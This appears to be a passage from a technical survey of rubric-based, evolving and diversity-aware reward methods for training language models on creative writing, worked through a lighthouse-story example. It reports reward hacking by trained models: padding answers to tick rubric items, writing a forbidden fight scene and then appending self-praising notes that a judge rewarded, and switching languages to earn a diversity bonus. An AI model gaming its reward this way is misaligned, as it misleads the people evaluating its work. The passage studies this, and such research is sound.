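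Adding one broad criterion worked better. It covered whether the response answered the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. With this criterion, the weighted-sum model's appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, even though the judge applied it badly. In a sample of cases where the judge refused to give the untrained model's answers credit for it, another model rated 52% of the refusals unjustified. A heavily weighted criterion for originality might also help despite an unreliable judge, but the study didn't test one, and LLM judges may recognise originality less reliably than relevance.

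For writing, the same study found an improvement instead of a decline. Ordinary rubric training raised appropriateness by 16 points, and two LLM judges who compared answers without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. Merely mentioning a rubric item, the easiest trick in medicine, earned no detectable reward in writing. Giving one mark for the whole list still did better than the weighted sum, at 66.0 compared with 58.4 in one training run.

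This is important evidence against the general claim that fixed rubrics ruin writing. But for writing, appropriateness meant answering the main request first, suiting the user, leaving out useless material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones, so a conventional story could score full marks. Also, the judges were language models, which sometimes prefer machine prose to expert prose, so their preference for the trained model doesn't show that it wrote more original stories.

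### When the total hides a decline

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (October 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ordinary chat prompts and sorted the rubric criteria into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total rubric score rose throughout training, but the score for communication style stagnated. Scores for conciseness, which made up about a third of that dimension's weight, fell steadily.

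The total is a weighted average of the dimensions, so a dimension with little weight can get much worse without changing the total much. If style has 5% of the weight, a 20-point drop in style lowers the total by only 1 point, which the model can easily recover by listing more facts. In the chat rubrics, the dimensions that improved had much more weight than the ones that stayed flat or got worse.

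Xia and colleagues tried making the dimensions count equally. For each dimension, they compared the responses in a group and rescaled the results, as GRPO does with the total reward, then took an unweighted average across dimensions. On Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult chat prompts, the model averaged 72.5 late in training, compared with 67.4 for ordinary rubric training and 61.8 before training. The total rubric reward was about the same under both methods, so the improvement came from spreading the gains more evenly across dimensions. In medicine, where the weights were already more balanced, the method beat ordinary training by only 1.9 points and did no better than randomly dropping criteria.

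Weighting dimensions equally would help originality most where a rubric includes originality but gives it little weight. If the lighthouse rubric had an extra criterion for inventive form worth only 1 point, the log would score 7 out of 11 and the conventional story 10. In a group of 15 conventional stories and one log, ordinary GRPO would give the log an adjusted reward of −3.87. If the name, the resolution and the sensory description were instead grouped in one dimension called "story elements", and inventive form were in another, the log would get −3.87 on story elements and +3.87 on form, and tie with the other stories on everything else. Its average would be zero, the same as theirs, so the update would no longer discourage logs.

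But this depends on how someone groups the criteria into dimensions. If "named protagonist" and "conflict resolved" were separate dimensions, the log would score lower on two and higher on only one. If the rubric had no criterion for form, weighting the dimensions equally wouldn't help the log. Xia and colleagues found that the rubric for a single prompt covered only two to five dimensions, so a rubric is fairly likely to leave some qualities out entirely. Their study doesn't show that originality declined, because none of the five chat dimensions measured it.

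### What happened to creative writing

Hou and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of a fixed rubric on originality, because they report a score for each of the 22 criteria in Creative Writing V3. They compared stories from a model before training, after ordinary training with a weighted sum, and after training with their method, RISE-RL. The model wrote six responses to each of 32 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored them out of 20 on each criterion.

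| Criterion | Before training | Ordinary rubric training | RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions | 15.95 | 16.66 | 17.41 |
| Coherent | 15.32 | 14.93 | 16.19 |
| Elegant prose | 12.79 | 12.41 | 13.47 |
| Meandering (lower is better) | 6.99 | 8.26 | 6.19 |
| Overwrought (lower is better) | 8.38 | 9.71 | 7.94 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative (lower is better) | 9.19 | 8.84 | 8.13 |

Ordinary rubric training made the stories follow instructions better but worsened their coherence and style. With the fault scores reversed, the average across all 22 criteria was 13.2 before training and 13.1 afterwards, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Scores worsened most on the criteria for overwrought, meandering and flowery writing. This would make sense if the model had learned to include more of everything, as the medical models did.

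The score for being unsurprising or uncreative improved slightly, by 0.35 points. This is the only direct evidence in these studies about anything like originality, and it goes against the prediction that fixed rubrics make writing more conventional. But the evidence is weak because the change is small, Hou and colleagues give no margin of error, and the only judge was a language model. The prose also became more ornate, which an LLM judge could easily mistake for creativity.

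RISE-RL tries to teach the model to meet the criteria it keeps failing. For each prompt, it multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of responses that failed that criterion. It then takes the criteria with the highest results, five at most, and includes them in the prompt as hints. The model writes new responses with these hints, and RISE-RL keeps the ones that score above the average of the unaided responses. It trains the model to produce similar text without the hints. After a while, it removes the hints and continues with ordinary rubric training.

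The method did better than ordinary training on all 22 criteria, but it only explores in directions the rubric already covers. If all the stories in a group met every criterion in the lighthouse rubric, as the conventional one does, the method would have nothing to hint at. If some were logs, the most likely hints would be to name the keeper and resolve the conflict.

Hou and colleagues also report that RISE-RL made the six responses to a prompt 5.8% more varied than the untrained model's, on a score based on an LLM judge's comparisons of wording, structure, viewpoint, tone and imagery. Such variety is useful, and some developers reward it explicitly, but six stories can differ from one another and still all be conventional.

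One published example raises doubts about the judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt asked for a scene from a gladiator's day and said not to write a combat scene. The ordinary rubric-trained model wrote a fight anyway, then added a note explaining how the story used sensory details and political context. The RISE-RL model also wrote a fight, in which the hero drives a sword into his opponent's side, and ended with lists of the smells, sounds and emotions it had included. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the RISE-RL story the highest score for following instructions, 17.17, compared with 14.17 for the untrained model's story. The models plausibly learned to add such notes from training on a checklist, and the notes resemble the self-praise that Huang and colleagues' extra rubric was meant to stop.

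In these studies, only Hou and colleagues published a separate score for something close to originality. Rubicon's writing tests included a similar score only as part of a total, and the other studies suggest a risk but don't test for it. Hou and colleagues' score doesn't show whether a surprising story is novel compared with the model's other stories or with published fiction. To test that, an expert panel could rate the 192 stories that the researchers already have from each model.

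## Rubrics that change during training

Unlike the teachers Sadler describes, a developer training a language model is free to add an emergent criterion as soon as a response reveals it. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 automate this by having a language model read the latest responses during training and write new criteria, which then affect the reward. If this works, the lighthouse story told as a maintenance log could earn points for a merit that the rubric's author did not anticipate.

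### Criteria written before and after reading

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing responses leads to better criteria. GPT-4o judged which answer was better in 350 pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone, and 66.8% when it read eight sample answers before writing the rubric. On about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers, its accuracy was 67.1% without a rubric, 55.2% with one written from the prompt alone, and 64.7% with one written after reading samples. Reading samples recovered most of the lost accuracy there but did not beat using no rubric.

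Their own method did better, with 73.3% and 73.7%. When more than two of the eight samples meet a criterion, the method splits it into narrower ones. It also discards criteria that score a weak model's answer above a strong model's. This filter makes sense on average, but it relies on the stronger model always writing the better answer. If the weaker model wrote the maintenance log, the filter would discard the criterion that credited it.

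### EvoRubric's loop

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, train one model both to write responses and to write the criteria for scoring them. Each prompt starts with a base rubric of two to eight criteria, which never changes. Training then repeats six steps:

1. **Sample responses.** The model writes eight responses to the prompt.
2. **Propose criteria.** The same model reads the responses and the existing criteria, then writes four separate sets of new ones. Its instructions ask for differences that the existing criteria miss, and tell it to return an empty list if there are none.
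3. **Check validity.** A frozen copy of the model from before training rejects criteria that are wrong, trivial, redundant or impossible to verify.
4. **Keep what tells the responses apart.** A separate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marks every response on the surviving criteria. A set counts only if it gives the responses different scores, and if those scores have a correlation above 0.2 with the average of the other sets' scores.
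5. **Score.** Each response gets a reward that combines old and new criteria.
6. **Update.** Training makes high-scoring responses likelier. It also makes the model likelier to write criteria that are valid, separate the responses and agree with the other sets.

The set that agrees best with the others enters a memory for that prompt, which holds up to ten criteria. A criterion leaves the memory once every response satisfies it. Apart from a penalty for very long responses, the reward in step 5 is

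R = B + ½M + ½C

where B is the score on the base rubric, M the score on remembered criteria and C the average score on the new sets. Each lies between −1 and 1.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, this loop scored 45.9 on Creative Writing V3, compared with 41.8 for a fixed rubric and 42.4 for a changing rubric written by a separate, untrained model. The gain is larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.3 points). But Guan and colleagues report only the total score, so their result is weak evidence about originality.

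### The maintenance log in the loop

Suppose the base rubric is the original lighthouse rubric, which gives the conventional story 1.0 and the log 0.6. A criterion that credits the log can't arise until the model writes a log. If the model writes a log 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight outputs will contain at least one.

The model must then identify what is good about the log and write a criterion that rewards it. It will certainly detect that the log is different, but it could just as easily write a criterion that deducts points for the missing name. Both criteria would separate the responses equally well, so step 4 can't show which one describes a merit.

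The validity check is a harder obstacle because, for writing tasks, its instructions exclude "highly subjective aesthetic judgments" and rigid requirements that the user didn't ask for. "Uses its form inventively" would probably fail as too subjective, and "is written as a maintenance log" would probably fail as a rigid requirement. A criterion such as "the keeper's fear shows in what the keeper records, without any statement of feeling" might pass, because a judge can check it against the text.

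If the model has a 50% chance of noticing the merit, and its criterion then has a 50% chance of passing the check, a useful criterion will appear on about 4% of visits to the prompt. Guan and colleagues visited each prompt four times during training, so such a criterion would have about a 14% chance of appearing at least once.

The agreement test could still exclude the set that rewards the log's merit. Suppose one set credits only the log, while the other three credit only things that the conventional stories do and the log doesn't. The correlation between the first set's scores and the others' is −1, so the first set doesn't count.

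Even a criterion that survives may not be enough for the log to win. The log scores 0.4 less than the conventional story on the base rubric, and the new sets have a weight of one half, so it must lead by more than 0.8 on them. If a set contained only the new criterion, the log would win by 1.1 to 1.0. If the set also had two criteria of equal weight that both stories met, the conventional story would win by 1.33 to 1.1. The loop can therefore add a criterion for an unforeseen merit and still discourage the story that has it, because the narrow criteria remain in the base rubric.

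### Comparing responses in pairs

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the original criteria and adds to them. At each step, o3-mini compares eight responses from the model in training with eight from an earlier version of it, pair by pair. It turns the differences into new criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight per prompt.

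Rubrics that change during training can reward merits the original rubric missed. In one example, a chemistry rubric gives points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful but earns nothing under the original rubric.

They also show why missing criteria matter, by assuming that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The difference between the ideal training update and the actual one is then at most

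G × W

where W is the total weight of the missing criteria and G measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The result says nothing about adding a wrong one, which would introduce a new error.

Rezaei and colleagues' method achieved a win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat responses, compared with 46.4% for fixed human rubrics. Much of the gain seems to come from longer responses. When adjusted for length, the win rate was 30.4% with their method, 28.0% with fixed rubrics and 28.2% for the untrained model. The new criteria mostly concerned evidence, practicality, organisation and reasoning.

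DR Tulu, a system by Shao and colleagues (2025) that writes research reports, uses evolving rubrics that work in a similar way. According to Guan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 proposes criteria based on the current responses, and a pool stores the criteria that distinguish between those responses. When Guan and colleagues used this approach for medical prompts, it scored 42.3 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 for a changing rubric written by a small untrained model and 45.1 for EvoRubric. These comparisons tested only DR Tulu's rubric method, not the full system, which also learns to search and cite sources.

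### Replacing criteria that every response meets

A criterion that every response meets adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect once GRPO subtracts the group's average. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace only these criteria. They keep criteria that every response fails, because these may describe something the model still has to learn.

They trained a small model to write video scripts and tried replacements that rewarded a desired quality, penalized a flaw in the current scripts, or did a mixture of both. GPT-5.4 scored the results on twelve fixed measures:

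| Rubric for each prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements that reward qualities | 73.96 |
| Mixture | 74.63 |
| Replacements that penalize flaws | 75.80 |
| Adapted version of Shao and colleagues' method | 70.37 |

GPT-5.4 also wrote both the original and replacement rubrics, so some of the improvement could reflect its own taste, although Tian and colleagues report that human preferences also supported the gains.

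This rule works against the maintenance log. In a group of conventional stories and one log, all of them meet the criteria for following the prompt, sensory description and correct language, so these criteria, worth 6 points, can be replaced. "Named protagonist" and "conflict resolved" have to stay because the log fails them. To outscore the conventional stories, the log would need replacements that favoured it by more than 4 of the 6 available points.

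Penalizing flaws might help original work more than rewarding qualities would. The criterion "The narrator explains what the keeper is feeling" describes a fault of many conventional stories without prescribing a remedy. The log avoids this fault in one way, and another story could avoid it in a way nobody has thought of. Such a criterion still gives no extra credit for brilliance.

### Scoring a random part of the list

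*Rubric Dropout* describes a method that leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric at each training step and adds no new criteria. The selection is the same for every response to a prompt. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is left out. In science, a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way an average score of 57.4% late in training, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training. In medicine, the gain was only 1.9 points.

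The method can't reward a merit that isn't on the list. The original lighthouse rubric has five criteria, and there are ten ways to keep three of them. The log ties with the conventional story in one of these and loses in the other nine.

Dropout could also undo most of the benefit of a good rubric. Under the repaired rubric, with its 5 points for inventive form, the log beats the conventional story by 11 to 10. If dropout removes three of the six criteria at random, the log wins in the 10 of 20 possible selections that keep the criterion for form, loses in nine and ties in one. In a group of 15 identical conventional stories and one log, the log's adjusted reward is +3.87 when it wins and −3.87 when it loses, so dropout lowers its average from +3.87 to about +0.19.

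Real stories differ in more ways than these, which would weaken the effect, but the problem follows from the method's purpose. *Rubric Dropout* includes a calculation showing that the noise the method adds is greatest for responses whose advantage rests on a single criterion. This discourages responses that exploit one criterion, but the algorithm can't distinguish them from a story with one extraordinary strength.

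Changing the weights instead of removing criteria has had mixed results. In *Rubric Dropout*, putting more weight on criteria that separate the current responses did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reduced the weight of criteria that duplicate one another, and averaged 63.0 on four chat and writing tests, compared with 60.2 for the original weights.

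### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested a changing rubric on fiction. They wrote all 13 criteria in advance but introduced one every 100 training steps. The newest criterion had half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest equally. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the original model compared every pair among eight stories, and a story's score was the share of its comparisons it won.

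Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is much stronger human evidence than most studies of rubric rewards provide. But it doesn't show that changing the criteria caused the improvement, because the annotators compared the trained model with the untrained original.

Automatic comparisons, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, help to separate the two parts of the method:

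| Training method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fixed criteria, separate scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, separate scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed criteria, pairwise comparison | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparison | 73.9% |

On this test, most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs. On Creative Writing V3, adding criteria gradually made more difference, so it's unclear which part matters more.

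Motwani and colleagues added "Originality and unresolved mystery" last, at step 1,200 of 1,300, to stop the model from pursuing novelty before it could write coherently. Averaged over training, originality had only about 4% of the weight, compared with about 20% for following the prompt, which came first. The late start could be a problem for the maintenance log, because 1,200 steps of training on other criteria might eliminate such logs before the model gets any credit for them. But the criteria are broad, such as a character with believable motives and an ending that feels earned or thought-provoking, and the log can meet these without a name or a resolution. Three random orders did as well as the planned one or better, with win rates of 73.9% to 81.0%, so there seems to be little reason to leave originality until last.

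### Why mistakes among the best responses matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a rubric that is accurate for most responses can still be a poor reward. When training penalizes drift from the starting model, ideal training multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This factor grows so quickly with the reward that high-scoring responses soon dominate.

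If the rewards of the original model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of responses by reward will make up 63% of the model's output after training, and the bottom half will make up less than 1%. Misranking two bad stories hardly matters, because the model will soon stop writing either. If quality is also spread evenly, a rubric that reverses the order of the top tenth lowers average quality about 8,100 (e⁹) times as much as one that reverses the bottom tenth.

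This makes a penalty on originality more serious if the most original stories tend to be among the best. The theory doesn't cover that case exactly, because it assumes that the reward depends only on a response's true quality, whereas a penalty on originality gives the more original of two equally good stories a lower reward.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to refine the rubric by comparing excellent responses. GPT-4.1 writes a first version, which scores a pool of responses by other models. GPT-4.1 then examines the two highest-scoring responses, works out what distinguishes them and revises the criteria. After several rounds the rubric is complete, and it stays fixed during training. They compared pairs from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with pairs from a better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with pairs from a varied group of strong models. The win rates are against the model Qwen3-8B:

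| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medical prompts | Strong pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% |
| One excellent pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% |
| Four excellent pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% |
| Four excellent, varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% |

Better examples led to better rubrics. In the medical runs, they also delayed the start of the decline in quality from about 60 training steps to about 160. Yet even the refined rubrics ranked fewer than half of the strong pairs correctly, counting ties as errors.

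Using other models' responses removes one obstacle for the maintenance log, since any model in the pool could write it and reveal the missing criterion. But the two responses GPT-4.1 compares are still chosen by their scores on the current rubric. Under the lighthouse rubric, two conventional stories with 10 points would always be chosen over a log with 6, so GPT-4.1 would never evaluate the log. An easy improvement would be to include a few low-scoring but unusual responses in the comparisons.

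### Quality, diversity and originality

Most of these studies set out to improve general quality, and their main results measure that:

| Study | Tasks | Originality or diversity in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Medicine, science, writing | Diversity of the criteria, not of the responses |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Chat, science, mathematics | None |
| Tian and colleagues | Video scripts | None |
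| *Rubric Dropout* | Medicine, science | Entropy |
| Motwani and colleagues | Fiction, medicine | Entropy and repeated phrases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat, medicine | None |

Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's choice of words is. Motwani and colleagues' model kept 93% of its original entropy, compared with 73% under a fixed rubric, and it repeated phrases less often than the original model did. In *Rubric Dropout*, entropy late in training on science was 0.347 with dropout and 0.295 without. These results suggest that changing the reward helps stop a model from relying on a single template, so unusual responses can still appear and be rewarded. They don't show that the responses are original, because a model can vary its wording and still tell the same story every time.

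### The costs of changing the rubric

Motwani and colleagues see changing the criteria during training as an advantage because the model has less time to exploit each one. When they trained models on one criterion at a time, overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, while the score on that criterion kept rising.

A rubric that changes during training can also change back. Suppose EvoRubric's memory holds a criterion that favours stories written as logs, and the model comes to write all eight responses that way. Every response now meets the criterion, so it is dropped from the memory. The base rubric still deducts 0.4 from each log, so the next conventional story will outscore them all unless the model rediscovers the criterion. Some turnover may be healthy, but the model could spend much of its training switching between forms.

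New criteria may also reflect incidental features of the responses they came from. In EvoRubric, three annotators checked the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts. The share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the training data to 5.1% after the fourth. Without the validity check, it rose from 12.1% to 39.1%. The validity check might also exclude good criteria for literary writing, but Guan and colleagues didn't do a similar audit for writing.

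Judging errors make this worse because they can make a useless criterion look informative. If eight responses all meet a criterion and the judge has a 5% chance of getting each mark wrong, at least one response will appear to fail it in about 34% of groups. Requiring different sets of criteria to agree should remove some of these false differences, but it could also remove a rare insight.

Finally, a reward of 0.8 early in training and 0.8 later may refer to different criteria, so the reward can't show whether the model has improved. Researchers solve this by also scoring outputs against fixed criteria. Guan and colleagues plot progress on the base rubric, Rezaei and colleagues use human-written criteria that training never changes, and *Rubric Dropout* uses the full list. These scores are comparable over time, but they can't credit unforeseen merits either. If EvoRubric did teach a model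 to write superb maintenance logs, the model's score on the lighthouse base rubric would fall from 1.0 to 0.6, but an expert panel that compared stories from several stages of training could detect the improvement.

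## Rewards that combine rubrics, comparison and novelty

The simplest way to make the lighthouse rubric favour the maintenance log is to add a criterion for originality. The criterion needs more weight if the judge applies it poorly, but that much weight can also reward nonsense. Several research groups have instead built rewards from separate parts, such as a check on requirements, a judgement of quality and a bonus for being different.

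### How much weight originality needs

Suppose the new criterion has a weight of w. The conventional story (A) doesn't meet it and scores 10/(10 + w). The log (B) meets it and scores (6 + w)/(10 + w). B scores higher if w is above 4, which is about 29% of the total weight.

This assumes a perfect judge. If the judge credits B with probability p and wrongly credits A with probability f, B wins on average only if

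w × (p − f) > 4

If the judge has the 26% recognition rate that GPT-5 showed on stories and never falsely credits A, w must exceed 15.4, or 61% of the total weight. If the judge also credits A 10% of the time, w must exceed 25. If it credits both stories equally often, no value of w is enough.

Such heavy weights are dangerous because the fluent nonsense (C) may also look original. If the judge gives C the credit, its points rise from 1 to 1 + w, which beats A's 10 when w is above 9. A sum can't make originality count only in a story that works.

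### RLMR: quality with a check on constraints

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models for creative writing with a quality score and a pass-or-fail check. The quality score comes from a model trained on 200,000 human choices between two responses. A second model turns the user's request into a checklist of constraints, such as a word limit, and passes a response only if it meets all of them. In one example, the user wants a slogan of at most 15 words. The quality model gives 9.0 to a 16-word slogan and 8.9 to one within the limit, but the check reverses their order because the longer slogan fails.

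A response that fails loses just enough points to end up below the group's average. Suppose n responses have a total quality score of S, k of them fail, and the best of those has a score of m. After a penalty of δ, the group's average is (S − kδ)/n. Requiring m − δ to be a margin γ below that average gives

δ = (n × m + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

If three responses score 8, 8 and 3, the second one fails, and the margin is 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. This lowers the second score to 4 and the average to 5.

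Liao and colleagues compared several rewards on the model Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reward used in training | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Plain average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| Full RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

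Full RLMR also filters out groups of responses that the model can learn little from, such as those where every response scores very high. This step accounts for 0.59 of its 0.80-point lead in writing quality over the plain average, so the penalty itself seems to help more with instruction following than with writing quality. Experts preferred RLMR's writing in 72.75% of paired comparisons. They also scored instruction following, content and overall performance separately, but not originality.

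The constraints come from the user's request, so this check wouldn't lower the log's score. But if a developer added "named protagonist" to the checklist, the log would fail the check. Suppose 15 conventional stories score 7 for quality and the log scores 9. With the usual margin of 0.5, the penalty is 2.53 and the log ends up half a point below the average. If the log scored 10, the penalty would be 3.53 and its final score would be the same. Higher quality can't make up for a failed constraint, so the checklist has to be short and contain only real requirements.

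### RLCS: a judge that explains its choice

Checking constraints still leaves quality to be judged. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCS, a system for training storytelling models. Its judge compares two stories, writes an analysis and then names the better one.

Professional screenwriters first chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs, without giving reasons. Gemini-2.5-Pro then judged each pair in both orders and explained its choices. The researchers kept about 1,400 pairs on which its choice matched the screenwriters' in both orders, and trained their judge to imitate the explanations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for choosing correctly on the remaining pairs and on new pairs for which several leading models had made the same choice.

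On 500 test pairs, the best version agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. A model of the same size that only gave scores reached 54.1%, barely better than guessing. The explanations may not account for all of this last gap, because a score-only model rates each story alone, while the RLCS judge is given both together.

RLCS turns the judge's choices into rewards by picking one story in each group at random as a reference. Stories that the judge prefers to the reference get +1 and the others get −1. In a human evaluation with 300 prompts, people preferred the trained model's stories to those of the same model before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons, and to Gemini-2.5-Pro's in 59.1%. They also preferred the trained model's stories in 62.7% of comparisons with a version that differed only in using the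 score-only judge. The last result is good evidence that a better judge leads to better stories.

It is weaker evidence about originality. Each prompt included an outline of the events, which left little room for an original plot. The reward is also coarse, because a brilliant story and a decent one both get +1 if they beat the reference. Requiring leading models to agree on the new training pairs probably removed many unusual stories, because models are likely to disagree about them.

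### Why a single score reduces variety

A model trained with a perfect judge could still learn to tell the same good story every time. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes this as mode collapse, in which training concentrates on a few high-reward responses and suppresses others that are equally valid. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) distinguishes mode collapse from a faulty reward. If one response has the highest reward, always giving that response maximizes the model's average reward, however accurate the reward is.

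Developers usually rely on a drift penalty to prevent this, but it does little for rare responses. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study the optimum of training with such a penalty. At a penalty strength of β = 0.001, which they call a common value, if two responses start out equally likely and one earns a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at that optimum.

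Training doesn't change the ratio between two responses that earn the same reward. If a rubric scored logs and conventional stories equally, the model would therefore still write one log for every 45 conventional stories, whatever the value of β. To become equally common, logs would need a reward that is higher by β × log 45, which is 0.38 when β is 0.1.

Researchers disagree about what happens before training reaches the optimum. In a simple model from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026), the push towards a type of response is its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose conventional stories and logs both earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02, while everything else earns 0. The average is 0.92, so both have an advantage of 0.08. The push is 0.072 for conventional stories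 and 0.0016 for logs, so conventional stories become even more likely relative to logs, although both earn the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable applies only to maximising the average reward alone. With a drift penalty in the objective, the optimum keeps some probability on every response that the original model could write.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a different model, in which a response's relative growth depends on its reward but not on how common it is. Under GRPO, equally correct answers then keep their relative frequencies, apart from random changes. Because each update uses only a small sample of responses, these changes accumulate until only a few types are left. In the standard model of such random drift, the probability that a type is the last one left equals its starting share, so the logs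 would almost certainly disappear. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves for a simplified setting that GRPO without a drift penalty ends on a single answer.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's "Diversity Decay Theorem" also covers two other training methods. In STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, the most common correct answer comes to dominate. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, evens out the probabilities of the preferred answers but doesn't make them differ in substance. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar state that the theorem doesn't cover every single-number reward.

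### What a diversity term changes

To counteract these losses, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add a term to the training objective:

diversity = a × entropy − b × similarity

Here a and b are weights, and similarity is the average similarity of two responses drawn at random. Entropy alone isn't enough, because sixteen rewordings of the same story can have high entropy. Suppose the similarity is 1 for two stories of the same type and 0.2 for two of different types. The average is 1 if every story is conventional, 0.86 if a tenth are logs and 0.60 if half are. The similarity term therefore rewards the first logs most and has less effect as logs become common. Under their assumptions, training with both parts settles on one stable mixture instead of a single answer.

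Too much weight on entropy makes bad answers likely again. In their formula, if the similarity penalty is small, each wrong answer is exp(−1/ε) times as likely as a right one, where ε is the total weight on entropy. Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 raises this ratio from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 148, and there are far more wrong answers than right ones. They recommend applying the similarity penalty only among correct answers, so that the model isn't rewarded for finding "diverse ways to be wrong". Stories have no answer key, so applying this to them requires another way to decide which ones qualify.

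*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a stronger drift penalty also preserves some of the original model's diversity but lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

### Rewarding responses for being different

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. The model should then produce each type of answer in proportion to its reward. If logs earn 0.6 and conventional stories earn 1.0, logs would eventually make up 37.5% of the output, even under the original lighthouse rubric. However, if the model could also write 50 distinct kinds of nonsense that earned 0.1 each, nonsense would make up 76% of the output. The method reduced collapse in molecule design and in reasoning puzzles with several valid solutions. Telling whether two answers are the same is fairly easy in those tasks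 but much harder with stories.

GX-Chen and colleagues set a quality threshold and adjust rewards so that all responses that reach it become equally likely. Among these, rarer responses get a larger reward to offset their lower initial probability. A log would receive the extra 0.38 only if its score reached the threshold, and 0.6 might be too low. An excellent story would also have no advantage over one that just passed.

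In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each response's quality by its diversity, a method called DARLING. A classifier groups the responses to a prompt by meaning, and a response's diversity is the share of the other responses that fall outside its group. For example, if two of four jokes about programming pun on "bug" and the other two differ from every other joke, each "bug" joke has a diversity of 2/3 because it differs from two of the other three. The remaining two jokes each have a diversity of 1.

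In a group of 15 conventional stories and one log, each conventional story differs from only one of the 15 others, so it would earn 1.0 × 1/15, or about 0.07, under the original lighthouse rubric. The log differs from all 15 and would earn 0.6 × 15/15, or 0.6. In a group of ten conventional stories and six logs, both types would earn 0.4. This kind of reward can therefore protect a form that the rubric underrates, without any criterion for it. But one piece of nonsense among 15 conventional stories would earn 0.1, more than any of those stories.

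The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 ordinary chat prompts and tested several rewards. AlpacaEval's win rates, adjusted for length, measure quality here:

| Reward used in training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Quality + diversity of meaning | 5.23 | 53.2% |
| Quality × diversity of wording | 3.59 | 53.8% |
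| Quality × diversity of meaning (DARLING) | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the variety, while DARLING kept all of it. Adding the quality and diversity rewards worked almost as well as multiplying them. Some of DARLING's gain in quality came from a separate change, which was to stop dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation. The same change raised the win rate of quality-only training from 48.7% to 52.6%, but it raised the number of distinct answers only to 2.28. The classifiers in the reward and the test were also trained on the same human labels, so the test of distinct answers rather favours DARLING.

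On a creative writing test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, DARLING was rated 905, compared with 659 for quality-only training. Against models with similar overall ratings, it won most often on "Interesting and Original" and "Avoids Cliche", so it was presumably weaker on other criteria. Still, these results are some direct evidence that rewarding diversity makes stories seem more original, at least to a language model.

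Rewarding unusual wording worked less well. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tried this in mathematics, the model earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

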